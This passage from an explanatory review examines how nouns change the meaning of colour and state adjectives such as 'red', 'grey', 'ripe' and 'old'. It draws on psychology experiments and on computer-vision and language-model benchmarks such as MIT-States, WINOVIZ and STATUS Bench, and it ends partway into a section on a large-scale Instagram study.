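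The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", which Smith and colleagues attribute to having few white or long fruits on their list. The best-rated white fruits were coconut, apple and pear, which are all white only on the inside, although the instructions had asked about outside colour. The students seem to have applied "white" to the inside because no fruit on the list was white on the outside.

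The model does allow for one kind of noun dependence. Adding "red" to a noun can only move the colour votes the noun already has to the entry for red, so if fire engines have more colour votes than bricks, a red fire engine comes out redder than a red brick. But the model has only one entry for red, so the votes for copper hair and for a ripe tomato would both go there, with no record that the two reds are different shades.

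Hampton (1996), in *Conceptual combination*, points out the further problem that a large weight on colour makes other red fruits score highly as "red apples". With the numbers above, a strawberry that shares no shape or texture votes with an apple scores 2 × 30 − 20 − 15 = 25 as a "red apple", compared with −114 for the brown apple. This is also higher than the red apple's score as an "apple". Hampton says Smith and colleagues accept that the model covers only how typical something is, and that deciding whether it belongs to the category needs something else.

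### Wooden spoons and grey clouds

The model's main assumption is that an adjective changes only its own dimension. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, tested this with 20 nouns whose properties tend to go together. They analysed ratings from 25 students, who judged, for example, how typical a small spoon is as a spoon, as a wooden spoon and as a metal spoon.

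| | As a spoon | As a wooden spoon | As a metal spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small spoon | 7.58 | 2.33 | 7.75 |
| Large spoon | 5.42 | 7.25 | 4.67 |

In the selective modification model, "wooden" changes the votes for material and leaves the votes for size unchanged. If small spoons are better examples of spoons than large ones, they should also be better examples of wooden spoons. But the students rated large wooden spoons as much better examples than small ones, presumably because people stir pots with wooden spoons and eat with metal ones. Medin and Shoben found violations of the model's prediction for 19 of the 20 nouns.

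Colour words had similar effects. Students rated a white cloud 9.08 as an example of a harmless cloud and 1.00 as an example of a threatening one, while a grey cloud got 1.92 and 8.92. So people infer something about the weather, as well as the colour, from "grey". Ratings can also depend on which adjective describes the example and which describes the category. Brown grass was a fairly good example of short grass (6.61), but short grass was a poorer example of brown grass (3.83). Medin and Shoben suggest that whatever turns grass brown probably also keeps it short, while short grass need not be brown.

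Smith and colleagues responded to the spoon example by pointing out that most people have handled wooden spoons, so they may remember that these are large instead of working it out from "wooden" and "spoon". Hampton agrees, and argues that nobody should expect a theory of how concepts combine to predict such facts.

Memory explains some of what people add to a phrase, but not all of it. Hampton gives the example of a "beach bicycle". People who have never come across one suppose that it has wide tyres, because ordinary wheels would sink into the sand. Medin and Shoben also doubt that people could store all the links they would need. For instance, larger animals often live longer, but larger dogs have shorter lives, so a general rule about size would be wrong for dogs.

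Even if the reply is right, the difficulty remains for a learner. A system that had learned "wooden" from crates and desks would still need another source of information about spoons.

### When grey is closer to white

Medin and Shoben's second experiment bears more directly on colour words. They gave 46 students sets of three phrases, such as "white hair", "grey hair" and "black hair", and asked which two were most similar and which two were least similar. The experiment used 16 sets of adjectives, each paired with three nouns. Each student saw each set with only one of its nouns, so nobody could adjust their answers about hair by comparing it with clouds.

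For hair, 73 percent of people chose white and grey as the most similar pair, and 27 percent chose grey and black. Grey and black was the more common choice for clouds (57 percent, against 43 percent for white and grey) and for bears (77 percent against 23 percent). Nobody chose white and black for any of the three nouns.

The cloud result is well known, but the evidence for it is weak. About 15 students judged each noun, so the majority for clouds was only about two people. But the shift from hair to bears is large, and 13 of the 16 sets shifted by at least 20 percentage points between nouns. Among black, blue and green, 88 percent picked black and blue as the closest pair for shoes, but 87 percent picked blue and green for eyes. Brass and gold were the closest pair for railings, and gold and silver for coins.

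Smith and colleagues' model can't produce these reversals as it stands. One could relax it so that "white" also gives a few votes to grey. White would then be closer to grey than to black, but it would be closer by the same amount for every noun. One could also split "gold" into colour and value, and let colour count for more in railings and value for more in coins. That repair works for metals, but "white", "grey" and "black" don't obviously split into anything similar. (Simply adding a fixed vector for the noun to a fixed vector for each colour word fails for the same reason, since it leaves the distances between the colours unchanged.)

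Medin and Shoben's own explanation is causal. People's hair turns grey and then white as they age, while grey and black clouds both mean a storm. Neither explanation applies to bears, though "white bear" may make people think of polar bears, in which case the colour word identifies a species.

If the causal explanation is right, the students may have used the same grey both times and judged how alike the things themselves were. In that case, the experiment doesn't show that "grey" names a paler shade for hair than for clouds. The result still counts against any theory on which the similarity between two phrases depends only on the similarity between their adjectives, but it is weaker evidence about which shades "grey" covers.

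In a third experiment, Medin and Shoben tested how far people tolerate an unusual colour. They chose pairs that almost all of 24 students thought occurred at most once in a hundred cases, such as yellow cherries (which do exist) and yellow blood. Another 14 students rated from 0 to 10 how well each thing would still belong to its category. Yellow cherries scored 4.29 and yellow blood 1.86. So knowing how rare a colour is for a kind of thing isn't enough to predict how readily people will accept an example in that colour.

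### Shrinking colour space to fit the noun

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors deals with shades directly by representing concepts in conceptual spaces, where each dimension is a quality and similar things lie close together. For colour, the qualities are lightness, hue and intensity, with hue arranged in a circle. Sileno and colleagues describe word meanings in such a space as convex regions, so if two shades count as red, every shade on the straight line between them does too.

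Gärdenfors proposes in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) that the noun first narrows colour space to the colours that such objects can have. The speaker then applies the ordinary colour words to this smaller region as if it were a complete colour space. In this way, the noun supplies a contrast class, which Winter and Gärdenfors (1998) define in *Evolving Social Constraints on Individual Conceptual Representations* as the set of things a speaker must distinguish the intended one from.

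Skin is his best-known example. No human skin is as white as snow or as black as coal, but skin varies from pale pink to dark brown. If we stretch that range to fill the whole of colour space, the palest skin lands where white belongs and the darkest where black belongs. For lightness alone, the simplest version of the stretch would be

L′ = 100 × (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

where L is the actual lightness, and Lmin and Lmax are the darkest and lightest values for that kind of object. Suppose that skin runs from 25 to 75 on a scale of 0 to 100. Skin with a lightness of 72 then moves to 94, which is close to white, and skin at 28 moves to 6, which is close to black. Walls come in nearly every shade, say from 5 to 95, so a wall with a lightness of 72 moves only to 74 and stays pale pink.

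This also explains how a speaker can call a beige elephant white but refuse to call a beige wall white. A learner would need the ordinary colour words, one general procedure, and the range of colours for each kind of object, which it could learn from pictures without captions. This makes the proposal one of the versions of "learn once and reuse" that require the least learning.

Wine fits this pattern only partly. The palest wines are called white, as expected, but English speakers call the darkest ones red instead of black. Catalan speakers call them "vi negre", or black wine, so the same range of colours can have more than one set of names, and a learner has to pick up the local one.

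The judgements about hair and clouds are even harder to explain. If people judge similarity in the stretched space, "white", "grey" and "black" have the same positions for every noun, so their order of similarity can't change. If people judge by the actual colours, the formula shrinks the distances from white to grey and from grey to black by the same factor, so whichever was larger stays larger. An uneven stretch could reverse the order, but the learner would need to know the shape of the stretch for each noun as well as the range. Gärdenfors could reply that Medin and Shoben's students were thinking about ageing and storms, which a theory of colour doesn't need to explain.

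It is also unclear which colours an object "can" have. Dye can make hair any colour, so if the range for hair includes dyed hair, it covers the whole of colour space, and copper is no longer the reddest hair available. The range therefore has to leave out dyed hair, but most people would surely say that someone with scarlet dyed hair has red hair too.

### The same colour on different objects

An experiment with 24 Dutch speakers tested this with photographs. Some showed hair and cars in a colour close to the best example of its name, such as bright red. Others showed them in a less central colour, such as copper. Participants had three seconds to decide whether each picture matched a phrase such as "red hair" or "red car".

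People accepted the less central versions 55 percent of the time when the object often looks that way, as hair does, and 27 percent of the time when it doesn't. The gap supports Gärdenfors's view that the noun moves the boundary. But more than 80 percent of answers also accepted the bright red hair. The noun seems to have added copper to what counts as red without removing scarlet, whereas a strict reading of the mapping would replace scarlet with copper. However, these averages cover seven pairs of objects, and only two of the pairs tested colour words. The rest tested words such as "striped" and "wooden".

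Objects also affect which name people give to a borderline colour. Holger Mitterer and Jan Peter de Ruiter (2008) showed people the same shade between orange and yellow on drawings of carrots and bananas. People were more likely to call it orange on a carrot and yellow on a banana. Mitterer and colleagues (2009) used the middle light of a traffic signal, which Dutch speakers call orange and German speakers call yellow, although the lights look much the same in both countries. When the light was an in-between shade, each group tended to use its own language's name for it, but the two groups didn't differ on carrots, bananas or socks. For traffic lights, people seem to have relied more on what others call the colour than on what they had seen. This suggests that a learner could get some of this knowledge from text.

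A noun can lead people to apply a colour word more loosely even when the object has no usual colour. In one of Hampton's experiments, people saw letters in shades between blue and green. In roughly 10 to 20 percent of trials, they accepted "blue H" for a letter whose colour they had classed as green when they had to choose between blue and green. This happened when the colour was only slightly closer to green and the shape was a very good H. On the intersective account, a thing that isn't blue can't be a blue H, however good an H it is. Hampton proposes that people judge the overall match, so a good fit on shape can make up for a poor fit on colour.

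### How quickly people check a phrase against a picture

If people have to adjust "red" to suit its noun, the adjustment might take time. Researchers usually look for this delay by giving people a phrase, then a picture, and timing how long they take to decide whether the two match. In early work from 1979, people who had heard "burning house" responded fastest to a picture of a burning house, and people who had heard only "house" responded fastest to a picture of a typical house. Researchers recording brain activity have since found a response to simple phrases about 200 to 250 milliseconds after the noun appears. A 2016 study found this response for adjectives such as "dead" but not for ones such as "large", whose standard depends on the noun.

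*Compositional parsing in adjective-noun phrases* (Iwan and Wittenberg, 2026) compared colour words with size words. In the first experiment, 48 people saw words such as "red", "square" or "red square", followed by a coloured shape. They responded in 565 milliseconds on average after two words and 610 after one. Most of the difference came from slow responses to nouns on their own, and "square red" worked about as well as "red square". With "big" and "small" cars and boats, the averages were 666 milliseconds after two words and 698 after one, but this difference was no longer reliable once the analysis allowed for differences between individuals.

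A third experiment tested both kinds of adjective on the same 96 people:

| | Adjective alone | Adjective and noun |
|---|---|---|
| Colour words | 691 ms | 661 ms |
| Size words | 745 ms | 728 ms |

People were reliably slower with size words than with colour words. However, the benefit of adding a noun didn't differ reliably between the two, so the results don't show that people combine colour words with nouns differently from size words. Iwan and Wittenberg think participants matched separate features to the picture, colour to colour and shape to shape, without building a meaning for the whole phrase.

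In this design, a picture that didn't match a two-word phrase had both the wrong colour and the wrong shape. "Red diamond" might come before a green square, for example, but never before a green diamond. A participant could therefore answer correctly after checking only the colour.

The colour trials also used squares, diamonds, cars and boats, which are not associated with a particular shade of red. A faster response to "green boat" than to "big boat" therefore gives little evidence about phrases like "red hair" or "white elephant", where the listener may have to adjust the shade. To measure how long this adjustment takes, an experiment could time people as they check "red hair" and "red car" against pictures of each object in the same copper and scarlet. It would also need pictures with the right colour on the wrong object, so that people could not ignore the noun.

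## State words: ripe, old, wet and sliced

A lemon turns yellow as it ripens, while a coffee cherry usually turns red. Utama uses these fruits in *Evaluating Attribute-Object Compositionality in Text-Image Multimodal Embeddings* to show how differently one attribute can change the look of different objects. "Ripe" describes a state, a condition that an object can enter or leave. A lemon becomes ripe on the tree and stops being ripe when it rots. A wet road can dry, but some states are permanent, such as an apple being sliced. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (2024) limits the term "state" to conditions visible in an image, so a bicycle being stolen would not count.

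How a state looks depends on the object more than how a colour looks does. White elephants and white snow are both pale, so someone who had seen only white snow could still guess which of two elephants was white. Someone who knew ripeness only from lemons, and so picked coffee cherries when they were yellow, would pick most varieties too early. "Ripe" names the outcome of a process, and that process acts on different materials. The green pigment breaks down in both fruits, but the colour that replaces it depends on the other pigments in the skin. The closest case among colour words is "white" in "white wine", which also depends on a process.

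### What stays the same from one object to the next

"Ripe", "sliced" and "molten" all name outcomes of a process, but they differ in how much of the appearance stays the same from noun to noun. For "ripe", only the stage stays the same, between unripe and overripe. The colours can even conflict, since yellow skin means that a lemon is ripe but that a cucumber is past its best. Sliced bread and sliced beetroot both have flat cuts and thin pieces, although the cut faces look very different. Melting removes an object's shape, and Isola, Lim and Adelson point out in *Discovering States and Transformations in Image Collections* that melted chocolate, sugar and butter all look smooth, "goopy" and dripping. Not every material looks like this when it melts, since molten steel glows and melted ice is just water.

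The standard for "old", like that for "small", depends on the kind of object. A fifteen-year-old cat is old, while a fifteen-year-old building is fairly new. Both are judged by age, but a photograph shows an animal's size much more directly than its age. The noun therefore affects both how many years count as old and how those years show. The opposite of "old" also depends on the noun. In Isola and colleagues' examples, it is "young" for tigers and iguanas and "new" for laptops and shoes.

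"Wet" always describes a surface with water on it. A wet road darkens and reflects headlights. A wet cat's fur clumps together and lies flat, so the cat looks thinner. In both cases, most of the visible change comes from what the water does to the material. "Mossy" carries over more easily from one noun to another because the moss itself is visible and looks much the same on a branch as on a wall.

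### Inferring "old" from cracks and wrinkles

If old things share no single look, a system needs some other way to recognise them. Li, Zhao and Su (2026), in *From Model Patterns to Abstract Semantics in Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, argue that viewers infer many attributes, especially abstract ones, from concrete cues rather than perceiving them as basic visual concepts, and that the context determines which cues matter. "Old" is inferred from cues such as "weathered" and "cracked" in "old building", and from cues such as "faded" and "wrinkled" in "old cat". "Tall", "wide" and "long" together suggest "large". A system that inferred attributes this way would not need to store a separate "old" for each noun.

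The idea works best for "old". Cracks look fairly similar on a wall, a road and a plate, so it replaces one word that carries over badly from noun to noun with several that carry over better. However, the cues are evidence of age, not the meaning of "old". A well-kept eighteenth-century house can be free of cracks, and a hairless Sphynx kitten is already wrinkled. The cues also don't determine how many years make a cat old, and a learner still has to find out which cues to look for in cats.

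"Ripe" is harder to explain this way. Many of its cues are colours, and the same colour can be evidence for different states, as with the lemon and the cucumber. Combining the cues therefore works only if the system already has information about how that fruit ripens, so the explanation assumes the noun dependence it was supposed to explain.

"Sliced" requires little inference because flat cuts are already a concrete visual feature. Li and colleagues allow for this, since their method can fall back on details of the image to choose a concrete word. "Wet" depends partly on the noun. Droplets are good evidence on almost any object, but a dark, shiny surface suggests water on a road and not on a black cat.

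Li and colleagues built a recognition method, CLEAR, on this idea, and it scored higher than the same base model trained alone. But the scores are for whole datasets, so they don't show whether recognition improved more for "old" than for "sliced".

### MIT-States and its labels

One of those datasets is MIT-States, the collection of about 53,000 photographs that Misra and colleagues used. Isola and colleagues built it in 2015, and they used word statistics from the web to avoid nonsensical pairs. For an adjective A and a noun N, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

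PMI(A, N) = log [P(A, N) / (P(A) × P(N))]

P(A, N) is the probability of a phrase such as "ripe banana", and P(A) and P(N) are the probabilities of the separate words. The score is 0 if the phrase is as common as one would expect from the two words alone, and rises as the phrase becomes more common. If an adjective had an opposite, Isola and colleagues used the lower of the two scores, so "cooked" scored well with "fish" only if "raw" did too. They took the top 20 adjectives for each noun and dropped those that scored below the list's average, which left about nine per noun.

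They then searched Bing for each phrase and downloaded up to 50 images. Crowd workers removed the images that didn't show the noun, but didn't check whether the adjective applied. If a search for "old bear" returned a photograph of a young bear, the photograph could stay in the dataset labelled "old".

Each image also has only one attribute label, although a piece of fish can be both sliced and raw. Isola and colleagues knew this but assumed, for simplicity, that every image has one dominant state. Utama notes that a photograph may fit several of the dataset's attributes or objects. In one of Utama's examples, the photograph is labelled "straight desk", but the model ranks "empty table" first and "straight desk" fifth. The model's first answer counts as wrong even though it may describe the photograph well.

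Isola and colleagues used the dataset to test how well states carry over to new nouns. They trained one classifier for each adjective and tested it only on nouns that they had left out of its training. The score of adjective A for image I was, in essence,

g(A | I) = σ(w_A · f(I))

where f(I) is the image's embedding, w_A is a list of weights for the adjective, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The noun doesn't appear in the formula. This is the strict version of "learn once and reuse", with the same test for "old" whatever the object.

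The classifiers were reasonably good at identifying which changes a collection of photographs showed, such as raw to cooked. They scored 0.39 on a measure of how high the right changes came in a ranked list, compared with 0.11 for a random order. They stayed above chance even when the training nouns were quite unlike the new one. But some states carried over better than others. The ranking of computers from old to new got worse quickly once Isola and colleagues removed similar nouns, and they suggest that it relied on old and new laptops. The ranking of rooms from cluttered to empty held up better, since clutter looks busy almost anywhere. These are only two examples, but they fit the idea that "old" has to be learned from closely related objects.

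When the system had to choose one state for each photograph, it matched the label only about 12 percent of the time. Problems with the labels may explain some of these failures. In *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers 500 images from MIT-States. For each image, the workers chose the best and second-best attributes from those the dataset pairs with that object. They answered "none of the above" or "I don't know" only 5 percent of the time.

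The workers' first choice matched the label in 32 percent of cases, and one of their two choices matched it in 47 percent. On 30 extra images with two obvious answers, one of the two choices was always right, so the workers were paying attention. Atzmon and colleagues estimated the label noise at about 70 percent and concluded that MIT-States is too noisy for evaluating attribute-object pairs.

A label can be true even if a worker chose a different word. An apple labelled "sliced" could also be "fresh", for example. If a label was true but less obvious, the worker's second choice should often have matched it. However, a random second choice would still have raised the match rate to 42 percent, and the workers' real second choices added only five points to that. This suggests that many labels are wrong, although some mismatches could have come from images with three or four true attributes.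 The share of false labels is therefore probably below 70 percent, but still high enough that a small difference between two systems' scores on MIT-States means little.

### Asking language models about a rotten banana

*WINOVIZ* (Jin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) uses no images, which avoids the problem of noisy photographs. Crowd workers helped write its questions. They thought of two conditions for an object and a visible property that went with each, which for a banana might be ripe and yellow, and rotten and brown. They then wrote an everyday scene for each condition without mentioning the visible property. In one scene, a man wants a quick breakfast and finds that the only banana left is rotten. The model has to choose whether the banana is yellow or brown.

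The dataset has 1,380 examples, and the scenes come in pairs that share the same two answer options. A model that always chose the typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, would be right about the ripe banana and wrong about the rotten one. It would get half of the individual questions right but no complete pairs, so the pair score better tests whether the model takes the state into account.

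Jin and colleagues also wrote 200 "multi-hop" examples, in which the answers name other objects. Instead of choosing between yellow and brown, the model chooses between the colour of an egg yolk and the colour of a tree log. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from models that saw no worked examples:

| Model | Single questions | Pairs | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
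| GPT-4 | 90 | 81 | 72 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87 | 76 | 58 | 20 |
| FLAN-T5-XXL | 86 | 73 | 68 | 40 |
| LLaVA | 79 | 60 | 57 | 17 |
| LLaMA2 | 73 | 49 | 53 | 20 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

GPT-4 got about four in five pairs right without any pictures, so a model can learn a good deal from text alone about how particular objects look in particular states. The multi-hop scores are much lower but are weaker evidence about states, because a model may associate a rotten banana with brown and still fail to connect brown with a log.

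To find out where the models went wrong, Jin and colleagues split 160 examples into two steps. A model first had to work out the object's condition from the scene, then choose the matching property. GPT-4 got 96 percent of the first step right and 89 percent of the second. The other four models tested this way also did worse on the second step, which depends on knowing what ripeness or rot does to a particular object.

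Training on pictures may help with this. LLaVA, which is LLaMA2 with additional training on images, did better than LLaMA2 on the ordinary questions even though it was given no images during the test, but it got slightly fewer multi-hop pairs right. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation for State Probing* (2025) reports a similar advantage when models had to track each ingredient's state through a recipe. A multimodal model with 72 billion parameters did better than a text-only model of the same size.

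Generating a picture of the scene didn't help. Jin and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make five pictures for each scene, and judged 66 of the 100 they checked by hand to be of no real use. Their published examples for the rotten banana show a yellow one.

### Recognising states in photographs

*Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* tested nine open models on photographs and found that they recognised objects well but were unreliable about physical states, such as whether an apple was whole or sliced. Later tests have been harder. Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025), in *STATUS Bench*, took 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos, each pair showing the same object before and after a change. For example, a door might be slightly open in one frame and fully open in the other. For each pair, a model had to:

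- match each of the two images to the right description;
- match each of the two descriptions to the right image;
- pick the correct description of the change from four options.

The strictest score counts a pair as correct only if all five answers are right, which would happen 1.56 percent of the time by guessing (0.5⁴ × 0.25). GPT-4o scored 10.89 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.19 percent, and most of the open models were close to chance. GPT-4o did better on positional states, such as open or closed (17 percent), than on functional ones, such as on or off (6 percent). Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

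These scores probably understate the models' ability to distinguish states. Most errors occurred when a model gave the same letter, "A" or "B", for both images in a pair. Ukai and colleagues forced one open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to give different answers by assigning "A" to whichever image the model rated more likely to be "A". The share of pairs with both descriptions right rose from 18 to 74 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent under this rule, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but the model's ratings clearly contained some information about the states that its ordinary answers didn't reveal.

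Training a model to attend to objects as well as hands can also help. *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?* (2026) describes a model trained this way, which matched or beat two similar video models on all the STATUS Bench tasks. Its advantage was most notable in identifying changes of state.

STATUS Bench keeps the object the same within each pair, so it doesn't test whether a model can apply "open" to a jar after learning it from doors. Jain, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Privacy Preserving Ordinal-Meta Learning with VLMs for Fine-Grained Fruit Quality Prediction*. They asked models to sort photographs of ten fruits into five stages: unripe, early ripe, ripe, overripe and bad. Without any examples, Google's Gemini was right 83 percent of the time. It got all the bananas and 95 percent of the lemons right, but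 only 63 percent of the apples. Qwen2-VL, a much smaller open model, averaged 43 percent. Each fruit had only 30 test images, so small differences between fruits may be due to chance.

Jain and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL on nine fruits and tested it on the tenth. Ordinary training raised its average to 57 percent but lowered its score on lemons from 43 to 38 percent. Meta-learning treats each fruit as a separate task and searches for a starting point that suits all of them. It raised the average to 86 percent and the score on lemons to 93 percent.

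A final version also used the order of the stages. Instead of choosing among five unrelated labels, the model estimated whether the fruit had passed each stage, given that it had passed the one before. The probability that a fruit has passed stage k is then the product of these estimates:

P(past stage k) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k

If the model assigns a 90 percent probability that a fruit is past unripe and, given that, an 80 percent probability that it is past early ripe, the probability that it is at least ripe is 72 percent. With this addition, the average reached 90 percent, and the figure for lemons reached 95 percent. The formula uses the place of "ripe" in the sequence, which is the only part of its meaning that stays the same from fruit to fruit.

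The model had seen no lemons in this training, but it had probably seen many in its original training on web data, so it wasn't learning about ripe lemons entirely from other fruits. The middle of the sequence also remained difficult. Even when Jain and colleagues trained the model on all ten fruits, the final version recognised every ripe and overripe fruit but only 70 percent of the early ripe ones. Mould and brown patches indicate decay in many fruits, whereas telling early ripe from ripe may depend more on how the particular fruit changes colour.

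Success with one state of an object also doesn't guarantee success with another. Gemini's perfect score on bananas was for ripeness. *BananaVLM* (2026) tested five newer Gemini models on diseases of the banana plant, and none got more than 42 percent right, though all scored at least 90 percent on a simpler identification task. Labelled photographs of diseased banana plants are much rarer than photographs of ripe and overripe bananas, which are common online. A specialised model trained on about 800 labelled images identified the disease correctly 92 percent of the time, and 83 percent on images from outside its training domain.

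## When learning attributes and objects separately fails

A program can label photographs with attribute-object pairs without learning any pair as a unit. One classifier estimates the probability that a photograph shows something ripe, another estimates the probability that it shows a banana, and the program multiplies the two to score "ripe banana". Researchers call this late fusion, or the visual product. It needs only 360 classifiers to cover all 28,175 possible pairs in MIT-States.

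The rules of probability give a slightly different formula. With x for the image, a for the attribute and o for the object,

p(a, o | x) = p(o | x) × p(a | o, x)

The last term is the probability of the attribute given both the image and the object. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Conditional Attributes for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, use this rule to argue that a system should take the object it has recognised into account when it judges the attribute. Wu and colleagues start from the same rule. The visual product drops the object from the last term:

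p(a, o | x) ≈ p(o | x) × p(a | x)

The shortcut can still account for noun dependence because x is the whole image, which usually shows what the object is. If a photograph certainly shows a banana, then p(ripe | x) is the probability that this banana is ripe, and the shortcut is exact.

When the image leaves some doubt about the object, the exact value minus the shortcut is

p(o | x) × (1 − p(o | x)) × [p(a | o, x) − p(a | not o, x)]

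The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so if the object is 99 percent certain, the shortcut is off by less than 0.01. The worst case is an even split. Suppose a close-up of green peel is equally likely to show an unripe banana or a ripe lime. The exact rule gives each of those pairs a probability of one half. The shortcut gives each of them only a quarter, and gives the same to "ripe banana" and "unripe lime", both of which the photograph rules out.

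Most photographs in these datasets are not close-ups of peel. If multiplying the attribute and object scores works badly on a clear picture of one object, the cause must be how the classifiers estimate the two probabilities.

### Green bananas and green limes

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a shop sorts 400 fruits by whether they are ready to eat, and it rejects limes that have turned yellow.

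| | Ready | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Green bananas | 0 | 100 |
| Yellow bananas | 100 | 0 |
| Green limes | 100 | 0 |
| Yellow limes | 0 | 100 |

Half of the green fruits are ready, and so are half of the yellow ones. A classifier given only the colour therefore gets 200 of the 400 right whatever rule it follows, which is no better than chance. If it is also given the type of fruit, it can get all 400 right.

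Nobody has to tell the classifier the name of the fruit, because bananas are long and limes are round. It does have to be able to combine shape with colour, and the simplest classifiers can't. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above zero. Let colour be +1 for green and −1 for yellow, and let shape be +1 for long and −1 for round. The score is then

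w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape + b

The two ready fruits are the yellow banana (−1, +1) and the green lime (+1, −1), and their scores add up to 2b. The scores of the green banana (+1, +1) and the yellow lime (−1, −1) also add up to 2b. To sort all the fruit correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four rows right.

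Real image features are much richer than two numbers. If a large network already has a feature that responds specifically to green bananas, a linear classifier on top of it can succeed. Still, Karthik, Mancini and Akata (2022) argue in *KG-SP* that the original visual product was too simple, because it used linear layers for attributes and objects on one shared set of features. They argue that the two tasks need different features, since an object's overall look identifies it, while a state such as "wet" shows in local details.

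A more flexible classifier doesn't help if the pair is missing from training. Suppose the shop's training photographs include no green limes, so that every green fruit in them is unready, and so is every lime. A sensible learner would reject a green lime, whether or not it was given the fruit's name. The exact rule is no better, because there are no examples from which to learn p(ready | lime, x). Such gaps are common even in very large datasets. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images.

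Images with several objects cause a different problem. If a green banana lies next to a green lime, "ready", "not ready", "banana" and "lime" all correctly describe something in the photograph. All four classifiers should give high scores, so all four products should be high, including the wrong one for "ready banana". The argument that the shortcut is exact assumed only one object per image. Wu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with images that contain several attributes, where an attribute module that works without the object may score "blue" and "striped" about equally, with no way to determine which one belongs in the pair.

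### Turning two classifiers into one

Misra and colleagues tried to get around multiplication in 2017, well before CLIP. They first trained a linear classifier for each attribute and each object on features from a fixed image network, so that each classifier was a list of 1,024 weights. A second network, T, took the weights for an attribute and an object and produced a new list of weights for the pair:

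p(pair | x) = σ(T(wₐ, wₒ) · f(x))

Here f(x) is the list of image features and σ, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. During training, the score had to be high only for images that showed both the attribute and the object. At test time, T could produce a classifier for small elephants from the weights for "small" and "elephant", without any training examples of small elephants.

This would solve the fruit example. No linear test works for "ready" in general, but "green and round" is an easy linear test for a ready lime, as is "yellow and long" for a ready banana. T only has to produce the right test for each pair.

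Misra and colleagues trained T on 1,292 pairs from MIT-States and tested it on about 19,000 photographs of 700 other pairs. The program had to choose among the 700 pairs, so random guessing would be right 0.14 percent of the time. They also measured average precision. For each pair, they ranked all the test photographs by their score for that pair, and average precision is high if the photographs of the pair come first.

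| Method | First choice correct (%) | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute classifier alone | – | 2.2 |
| Object classifier alone | – | 9.2 |
| Multiplied scores | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Composed from word embeddings | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Composed from classifiers | 13.1 | 10.4 |

Multiplying the object score by the attribute score made the ranking slightly worse than using the object score alone. A good banana classifier puts bananas near the top of the list for "ripe banana", and because the test set had only about three pairs per object, a fair share of those bananas would be ripe. The attribute classifiers were much weaker, which Misra and colleagues put down to how varied the images of a single attribute are, and multiplying by a weak score can make a ranking worse. Suppose a ripe banana scores 0.9 for "banana" but only 0.1 for "ripe", while a tomato scores 0.2 and 0.8. The tomato's product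 is 0.16 and the banana's is 0.09, so the tomato ranks higher for "ripe banana". The object score alone still can't distinguish "ripe banana" from "peeled banana", since it is the same for both.

Some of the largest improvements from composing were on pairs such as "small snake", "old laptop" and "molten steel", and on attributes such as "young" and "huge". How these attributes look, or the standard for applying them, depends heavily on the noun. Multiplication tended to do better on pairs where the object alone was already the best predictor.

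T's advantage also grew as Misra and colleagues held out more of the pairs:

| Share of pairs unseen | Multiplied scores (%) | Composed classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| 0.3 | 9.8 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.4 |

The scores in the first row are so high partly because there were fewer pairs to choose from, so scores are hard to compare across rows. The comparison within each row is fair, and T's lead widens from 2.8 to 4.2 points even though T had fewer pairs to learn from. In another test, Misra and colleagues kept a fifth of the attributes and a fifth of the objects out of T's training entirely. On pairs made only from these, T got 10.1 percent right and multiplication got 7.1 percent. T seems to have learned something general about how to combine an attribute with an object, which the looser kind of reuse requires.

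The result doesn't show that the shortcut formula was to blame, however. T had several non-linear layers and learned from labelled pairs, while the visual product simply multiplied the outputs of linear classifiers. (Given the label noise in MIT-States, a gap of three points is also not a precise measurement.)

Later work gave the shortcut better classifiers. *Revisiting Visual Product for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* attributes its poor early results to limited network capacity and a bias towards pairs seen in training. With simple changes to the two predictors, it did as well as or better than recent methods on three datasets. Karthik and colleagues gave attributes and objects separate non-linear predictors and still multiplied the results. They tested this system, KG-SP, in the harder setting where a program has to consider every possible pair. The table shows the best accuracy on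 unseen pairs, in percent:

| Dataset | Original product | KG-SP | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 5.8 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| UT-Zappos (shoes and their materials) | 42.8 | 52.1 | 47.7 |
| C-GQA (everyday scenes) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

KG-SP's results can't be credited to its non-linear predictors alone, because it also retrains the image features and uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to discard unlikely pairs such as "ripe dog". But on two of the three datasets it beat every method that models the interaction between attribute and object, which would be hard to explain if multiplying the attribute and object scores were itself the problem.

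### The same comparison on Instagram photographs

MIT-States is small, so composing might have helped only because examples were scarce. In *Large-Scale Attribute-Object Compositions*, Radenovic, Sinha and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison at Facebook with 78 million Instagram photographs. They used hashtags as labels, which gave them 7,694 objects, 1,237 attributes and more than 280,000 attribute-object pairs that each occurred at least 100 times. They kept 30 percent of the pairs out of training.

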